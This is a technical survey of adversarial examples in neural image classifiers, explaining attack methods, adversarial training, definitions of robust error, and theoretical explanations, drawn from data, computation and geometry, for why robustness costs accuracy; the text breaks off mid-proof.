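# Adversarial examples and the cost of robustness in neural networks

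## Adversarial examples and five explanations for why robustness is costly

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small allowed range, so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is any rule that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. A trained network can label new photographs very accurately and still mislabel altered copies that look unchanged to a person. Some training methods make networks resistant to these changes, but the resulting networks take longer to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about what causes these drawbacks.

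Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, labelled "panda". They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files, and GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

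The term itself is a year older and comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They made the image network AlexNet label a varied set of pictures "ostrich", though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. Many of the altered inputs also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. Random noise had much less effect than deliberately chosen distortion. Networks still correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none of the digits with a far smaller, chosen distortion.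 Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit Biggio and co-workers with an independent discovery and trace the wider subject back to work on spam filters.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the increase is about $1{,}050m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large, they move the score by something like $2.7m$. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear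 for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising each pixel would increase the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce), then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

### Perturbation sets and robust error

A classifier's robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set $U(x)$, the set of altered versions of an input $x$ from which the attacker may choose. The two most common families of perturbation sets use the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the set contains every input in which no single value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it contains every input within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the original, which limits the total size of the change but lets the attacker distribute it across the values in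 any way.

These sets can be very different. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values can then change by up to about 3% of its range. If they all change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a radius of 1.74 could instead turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest alone, which is not possible within the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Any claim of robustness therefore has to include its norm and radius, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in its definition of an adversarial example.

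Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. It can never be lower than ordinary error, because leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation. It is also much harder to measure, because an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. Counting successful attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on robust error.

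### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbations that an attack can find for each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

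Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed version of $x$ that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

Each training step begins with the attack, which starts from a random point in the perturbation set and takes several small steps that increase the loss. Whenever a step leaves the set, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The trainer then updates the parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps, so each update required seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

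A network's robustness depends on how much effort training puts into solving the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mixture of clean images and images from their one-step attack, which reduced the error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. When Mądry and colleagues tried one-step training with large perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

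In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a wide network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training at radius 8/255 lowered this to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%. These figures are from 2017, but Robey found the same pattern in both networks tested when increasing a parameter that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose.

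Theorists usually study a highly idealized version of adversarial training called robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Given a class of classifiers and a training set, RERM picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on that set. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat it as the formalization of adversarial training. RERM always finds the worst perturbation and the best classifier in the class, while real training only approximates both and minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. A theorem that RERM succeeds therefore doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will.

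### Two meanings of "wrong"

The literature has two main ways to define when a classifier is wrong under perturbation. Here $h$ is the classifier, $c$ is the true labelling rule, and $U(x)$ is the perturbation set of an input $x$. The first definition requires $h$ to give every point in $U(x)$ the original input's label, so $h$ fails at $x$ if $h(z) \neq c(x)$ for some $z$ in $U(x)$. The second requires $h$ to label each perturbed point correctly, so $h$ fails at $x$ if $h(z) \neq c(z)$ for some $z$ in $U(x)$. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the first "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball"; "original-label" and "true-label" are plainer names.

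In a simple example, each input is three bits, all eight possible inputs are equally likely, and the true label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones. The attacker may flip one bit, which always changes the true label. For instance, flipping the last bit of 011, which is even, gives 010, which is odd. The example compares a classifier that computes the true rule exactly with one that ignores its input and always answers "even".

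| Classifier | Original-label robust error | True-label robust error |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 100% | 0% |
| Always "even" | 50% | 100% |

Under the original-label definition, the perfect classifier fails on every input and does worse than the useless one, but under the true-label definition it does better. Gourdeau and colleagues give the general form of this case as a reason to prefer the true-label definition.

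The two definitions agree whenever no allowed perturbation changes the true label, a condition that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call "truth proximity". This is a fair assumption for small changes to photographs. Gourdeau observes that it generally holds for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are far apart, but is less reliable for handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adopts a stricter convention, under which a perturbation counts as adversarial only if it doesn't change the true label.

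What a learner can achieve depends on which version is used. A training label is enough to check the original-label condition around a training point, but checking the true-label condition requires the correct labels of neighbouring inputs that nobody has labelled. For the true-label version, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a learner who sees only random labelled examples and knows nothing about their distribution can robustly learn only the most trivial classes of rules on bit strings, even if the attacker flips a single bit. For the original-label version, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust learning requires no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of robustness. Some authors use both versions in one paper. For example, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) introduce the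 problem with the true-label version in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* but prove their theorems about the original-label version. The original-label version is more common, and "robust error" without qualification refers to it.

### Some terms from learning theory

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with high probability. For a finite class of $N$ candidate rules, one of them perfect, a learner that picks any rule consistent with the data needs at most $(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ examples to get its error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ (here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, not a radius). For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 1,700 examples with a million rules and about 3,100 with a trillion. Because this bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, a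 learner can need relatively few examples even when the class is very large.

Most classes of interest are infinite, and for them the VC dimension replaces $\ln N$. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. Ordinary learning requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, apart from logarithmic factors.

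The Lipschitz constant of a function, a measure of its stability, is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If a classifier uses the sign of a score to choose a label, the score at $x$ is 5, and the Lipschitz constant is 10, then no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the label. The constant depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For the linear score above, with 150,000 weights of equal size $m$, it is about $387m$ under $\ell_2$ and $150{,}000m$ under $\ell_\infty$, which restates Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic.

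Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size $d$ of the problem, such as $d^3$, and consider exponential growth, such as $2^d$, intractable. When $d = 100$, $d^3$ is a million steps, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

### The explanations

In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why every known classification method was vulnerable:

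1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data contains enough information, but extracting the classifier from it takes an infeasible amount of computation.
4. A workable algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

They describe these possibilities as mutually exclusive, and each one does presuppose that the ones above it are false. Against the first, they point out that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. Their own results address the second and third. Against the second, they showed that if a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, RERM finds one nearly as good from a number of examples that grows only with $\log N$. In support of the third, they constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but intractable to learn robustly for a broad family of algorithms. The fourth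 was hard to rule out because the best defence they knew of still classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, added a fifth explanation, that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate but fragile one, and that the models people train may be too simple to be robust. The paper supports this with constructed tasks on which simple classifiers are accurate but only more complex ones are robust. The explanation is also meant to account for the loss of clean accuracy, since a model with too little capacity may have to give up clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. If so, the fall from 95.2% to 87.3% need not reflect any conflict in the images themselves.

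Three of the five explanations concern a resource: data in the second, computation in the third, and model size in Nakkiran's. If one of these is right, more of that resource should improve robustness, though the amount needed could be absurdly large. The first explanation implies that no amount of any resource will help, and the fourth implies that robustness is hard to achieve only because of the methods now in use.

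Nakkiran's explanation does not fit neatly into the sequence of explanations. The claims about data and computation concern the difficulty of learning, whereas the claim about size concerns only the task and would hold even with unlimited data and computing time. It also resembles the first explanation, but limited to small models, among which no robust classifier exists. More than one explanation can be true at once. Nakkiran gives the example that gradient-based training might settle on networks too simple to be robust even where robust networks exist, in which case the learning algorithm would fail because it chose networks that lacked the necessary complexity.

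## The view that no accurate classifier can be robust

If the first explanation is right, the limit lies in the data, and no training method can produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The geometric argument for this explanation is that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier makes only a few errors. The statistical argument is that an attacker may be able to easily reverse the features that make a classifier accurate.

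### How a few errors come to lie near almost every input

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds a fixed share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the easiest example is a sphere. A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions has coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$, each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, which is 0.045 when $n = 500$. If the first coordinate is the point's height, the poles are at heights 1 and −1, but about 97% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator.

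Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of this sphere. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap around a pole. A cap with 1% of the surface extends down to height $2.33 \times 0.045 \approx 0.104$. A typical point sits near height zero, so it is only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. About 99% of the sphere lies within 0.21 of the cap. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the typical distance, because the cap still extends down to height 0.21.

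Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this bound and tested it on an artificial task. The task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 for points on the inner sphere. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets of different sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum, so a better design could have increased that distance only slightly without also making fewer errors.

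The argument does not need a sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any concentrated space. For a distance $b$, let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $b$ from a set holding at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b)$, the proof takes two steps:

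1. Consider the inputs that are farther than $b$ from every error. If they held half the probability or more, then all but a share $\alpha(b)$ of the space would lie within $b$ of them. The errors occupy more than $\alpha(b)$, so at least one error would lie within $b$ of these inputs, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs are therefore within $b$ of an error.
2. Those inputs now form a set with more than half the probability. All but a share $\alpha(b')$ of the space lies within a further distance $b'$ of that set, and so within $b + b'$ of an error.

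Many familiar spaces are concentrated enough for this to matter. One example is the space of lists of $n$ independent values, where the distance between two lists is the number of places in which they differ. For a classifier with 1% error on lists of 10,000 values, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that an attacker can reach a misclassified input from at least 99% of inputs by changing 304 values, or 3% of the list. For lists of a million values, changing about 0.3% is enough. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such changes in polynomial time for these spaces.

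Mahloujifar and colleagues use the true-label definition of robust error, so the classifier really is wrong at the perturbed point. But their theorem assumes a classifier that already makes errors, so it does not apply to a perfect one. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that a perfect classifier for the two spheres needs only the length of the input. With a cut-off at 1.15, this classifier makes no errors on either sphere, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest number of examples.

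Gilmer and colleagues also found a perfect solution with a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After 50 million training points, all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients were in the range that gives perfect accuracy. After one million, 325 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$, because the errors in individual coefficients cancelled out on typical inputs. The spheres therefore show how a tiny error rate can coexist with widespread vulnerability, but they do not show that robustness is impossible.

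### Do images behave like points on a sphere?

Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, so applying these theorems to photographs takes an extra assumption. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. A generator is a function that turns a list of $d$ random numbers, each from a bell curve, into an image. The random lists are concentrated, and smoothness, meaning a small Lipschitz constant $L$, carries this over to the images. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length $\eta$ or less is at least

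$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. A random list has length about $\sqrt{d}$. If the images are scaled to the same typical length and $L = 1$, the perturbation is about 20% of an image's length when $d = 100$, but only 2% when $d = 10{,}000$.

Fawzi and colleagues then fitted generators with $d = 100$ to two image collections and estimated how smooth they were. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that at least a quarter of images must have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of the image. The measured figure was 0.2% for a network with adversarial training and 0.02% for an ordinary network of the same type. For photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the best network managed 1.4%. If the generators describe the images fairly, the limit does not explain why the CIFAR-10 networks lacked robustness, because the best one in the comparison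 was still fifty times less robust than the limit allows.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator and treated an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Their bound depends on $U$, the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of images that are either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a different label is at least

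$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If two classes are each spread evenly over half of the cube, then $U = 2$, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the bound is 99.94% for any number of pixels. A change of length 1 is small in this space, since turning a single pixel value from black to white is a change of that length.

$U$ can be enormous. Suppose the same two classes fill only a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this multiplies their density by about $10^{140}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ is about 7. The high density makes the theorem useless for these classes, but it does not make them safe, because they are hardly any farther apart than before. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations at the usual radius of 8/255, the bound guarantees nothing even when the classes are evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues report that this weakness comes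 from the cube itself, not from a gap in their proof.

Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten digits from the MNIST collection by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this changes the fundamental limit only by scaling it with the image. Consistent with this, doubling the width of the images doubled the perturbation needed to fool adversarially trained networks. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were still far easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety within CIFAR-10 classes, which lowers $U$. This explanation is plausible, but they could not measure $U$ for either collection.

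Some direct evidence suggests that the sphere is a poor model of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST but whose average distance from the images was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest, so errors can sit far out along a direction of high variation, away from most images.

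Human vision is also a problem for the geometric view. People misclassify some images, so if natural images were concentrated in the relevant sense, small perturbations could turn almost any photograph into one that people misread. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if people really are robust, a smooth, high-dimensional generator cannot be a correct model of natural images. Bubeck and colleagues similarly conclude that the generator's Lipschitz constant may have to be too large for the bound to be informative.

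### When the useful features are fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave the statistical argument, which doesn't depend on concentration. In its model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

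With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. Using the weak features therefore improves accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

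A cleverer combination of features cannot escape the trade-off. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct, and $v$ its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is $pu + (1-p)v$. Now attack an input with label $+1$ and a correct strong feature. After the attack, the weak features look like those of a $-1$ input, so the whole input looks exactly like a clean $-1$ input with a wrong strong feature. To be right on the attacked input, the classifier must answer $+1$, which is the answer that would be an error on the clean one. It therefore gets these attacked inputs right at rate $v$ and, by the same reasoning, those with a wrong strong feature at rate $u$. Its accuracy under attack is

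$$pv + (1-p)u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(pu + (1-p)v\big).$$

With $p = 0.95$, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the clean error rate, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More data cannot raise this limit, because the proof applies to every classifier, including one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unperturbed images.

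| Radius | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Mixing clean images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%. With small training sets, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on digits, but the benefit disappeared as the sets grew. A simpler test, telling 5s from 7s with a linear classifier, gave the result the model predicts. The classifier used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while its adversarially trained counterpart ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label was below a certain level.

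However, the conclusion is built into the model. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier for their task is both robust and very accurate. The strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the attacker controls the only information that could correct it. Researchers dispute whether photographs are like this. The drop in clean accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because it would also occur if Nakkiran is right that the networks are too simple. Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that present networks may rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when training takes those features away. This could be true even if perfect robust classifiers exist for images.

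### Calculating the best possible robust error

For a finite collection of images, one can calculate the limit without assuming a distribution. Suppose two images from different classes are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. An attacker with radius $\epsilon$ can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier must give them the same answer and so gets at least one wrong. If a collection of 100 images from two classes contains ten such pairs with no image in common, every classifier has a robust error of at least 10% on it.

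Finding the largest number of such pairs is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here a move of up to $2\epsilon$ has zero cost, and any longer move has the same fixed cost. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) credits Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) with pioneering this approach for two classes.

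With more than two classes, the calculation has to consider larger groups of images as well as pairs. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how reliably a classifier could label it under attack. Whenever an attacker can move images from different classes to the same point, their weights may add up to at most 1. The largest possible average weight is the best robust accuracy any classifier can achieve, including one that answers at random with chosen probabilities. If three images from three classes can all reach one point, their average weight is at most one third, so the robust error is at least two thirds. Checking only pairs would allow each image a weight of one half and give a lower bound of one half on the error, which is valid but too low.

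García Trillos and García Trillos extended the method from counting errors to other losses, including cross-entropy, the smooth loss that most networks are trained to minimize. They tried it on 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The lower bound rose with the radius, and at small radii, allowing for conflicts among three classes rather than only between pairs made little difference. The test shows that the calculation works on real images, but 200 digits are too few to establish much about the limits on image classification.

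### What the distance between classes shows

The same reasoning gives a simple check for larger collections. If every two images from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no conflicts exist and the transport bound is zero. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the collection is then perfect, because a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ leaves an image closer to its original than to any image from another class.

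Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), measured these distances in CIFAR-10 and other standard datasets and found them well above the usual perturbation sizes, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict on the images they measured. Pal and colleagues (2023) showed theoretically that robust classifiers exist for whole distributions when the data concentrate on small regions of the space and the regions of different classes lie far enough apart. In this case $U$ is huge and Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous.

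The measurements are good evidence that the classes in these collections don't overlap. They are much weaker evidence about unseen images, because samples in high dimensions are so sparse that even heavily overlapping classes look far apart. The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows this. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. A sample of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no opposite pair closer than that, and an attacker with radius 0.06 can make two inputs identical only if they are within 0.12 of each other. The classes would look extremely well separated by Yang and colleagues' test, and the transport bound on the sample would be zero. Yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on new inputs from the same source can exceed 19% accuracy under attack.

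The transport bound has the same weakness. The best classifier for a particular sample can fit chance features of that sample, so the calculated minimum error is on average lower than the true minimum for the distribution. A bound well above zero on a large sample would therefore be a strong reason to expect errors on new images too, but a bound of zero does not rule them out.

Human vision is better evidence on this point, because people label photographs they have never seen and mostly still label them correctly after an attack. A classifier with roughly human accuracy and robustness must therefore exist for perturbations that people ignore, which rules out the strongest form of the view for ordinary photographs. A weaker form could still be true, in which only the accuracy that networks have beyond the human level is impossible to keep under attack. Tsipras and colleagues note that people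 are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people disregard.

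## The view that robustness needs more training data

The second explanation is that robust classifiers exist, but networks have too few training examples to learn them. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, that resisted attack on nearly all of its training images. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. A network that does well on training data and badly on new data has overfitted, and the usual remedy is more data. They then constructed a simple task for which they proved that robustness requires more examples than accuracy.

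### Accuracy from one example

In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is $y\theta$ plus noise, where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt d$. The noise in each of the $d$ coordinates is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, even someone who knew $\theta$ could guess the label correctly from a single coordinate only 57% of the time.

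The learner sees one labelled example and uses $w = yx$, which is $\theta$ plus noise, as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input $x'$ with label $y'$, the classifier is right if the score $y'(w \cdot x')$ is positive. The average score is about $\theta \cdot \theta = 10{,}000$, because the noise in $w$ mostly cancels out. The standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the length of $w$, or about 3,650. The average is 2.7 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.3% of inputs. For other values of $d$ and $\sigma$, the average is roughly $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$ standard deviations above zero. One example is therefore enough in any dimension if $\sigma$ is at most a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$.

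### Why robustness takes more

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$, which is the sum of the absolute weights. After training on one example, most of each weight is noise, and the average absolute weight is about 4.85. With $\epsilon = 1/4$, the attacker can lower the score by about 12,100, which is more than the average clean score of 10,000, and the robust error is about 72%. The noise in the weights does little harm on clean inputs, but it greatly increases the amount by which the attacker can lower the score.

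A robust classifier does exist. With $\theta$ as the weights, the same attack lowers the score by only 2,500, leaving it at 7,500, which is 12.5 standard deviations above zero. But the learner cannot estimate $\theta$ accurately enough from one example.

Averaging $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. As long as this noise is still the largest part of the weights, the attacker can lower the score by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. This is less than the average score $d$ once

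$$n > 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2,$$

and since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the number of examples grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

At $d = 10{,}000$, two examples reduce the robust error to about 31%, and five reduce it to below 1%. With 100 million coordinates and $\sigma = 60$, one example still gives about 0.3% ordinary error, but 1% robust error takes about 170 examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved a guarantee with larger constants, in which $64\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 1% robust error at a lower noise level. That comes to 400 examples for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$.

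### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs nearly this many examples as $d$ grows. In the proof, they draw each coordinate of $\theta$ at random from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is the vector $m$, the average of $y_i x_i$ multiplied by $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. Given these examples, a new $+1$ input follows a normal distribution centred on $m$, and a new $-1$ input follows the same distribution but centred on $-m$.

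If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every $+1$ input and add it to every $-1$ input. Both clouds are then centred on zero, so the altered inputs carry no information about the label. Any classifier will misclassify half of them on average, regardless of its form or how much computation was used to find it.

The coordinates of $m$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of them is very unlikely to be more than $2\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that. The attack therefore almost always works if

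$$n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}.$$

Apart from constants and the logarithm, this matches the number of examples that is enough for the averaging classifier.

The bound is informative only in very high dimensions. With $\sigma = 0.6\,d^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, it stays below one example until $d$ is about 39 million. The bound is also an average over all possible vectors $\theta$, so an algorithm with some advance knowledge of $\theta$ could need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues therefore suggest that building more prior knowledge into networks could make them more robust.

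### Binary inputs

The need for extra data can disappear when the data have a different form. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of $\theta$ and of the input is 1 or −1. Each input coordinate equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $1/2 + \tau$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise, where $\tau$ is a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, each coordinate matches 60% of the time. One example is again enough to train an accurate linear classifier, with an error of about 0.003%. The classifier's average score is 400, and an attacker can lower the score by $10{,}000\epsilon$, so the classifier fails on most inputs once $\epsilon$ is above 0.04.

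Linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithm, to resist attacks of a size proportional to $\tau$. For attacks larger than $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth. But rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1, a simple non-linear step, recovers the original input exactly, because a change smaller than 1 cannot flip a coordinate's sign. After rounding, the classifier learned from one example has the same error with and without an attack. No such step can help in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear classifiers.

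### Experiments with smaller training sets

To test whether this holds for real images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For each subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best accuracy from any of their training settings. On all three collections, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

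Robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network was about 90% accurate under attack on MNIST, with a fairly small gap between training and test results. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding should help under the Bernoulli model. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with one that thresholds each pixel, and the network needed far fewer images to become robust. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this layer gave nearly the best robustness then known without any adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are more varied, thresholding made no significant difference.

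The experiments are good evidence that more images improve robustness, but they do not show that a shortage of images is the only problem. A training method that tended to pick fragile classifiers among those that fit the data would also produce a large gap between training and test accuracy.

### An upper limit on the data needed

The logarithmic bound that Bubeck and colleagues proved for $N$ candidate classifiers limits how much data robustness can need. In the simplest case, one candidate has zero robust error, and the learner picks any candidate that is right throughout the perturbation set of every training example. The proof has three steps:

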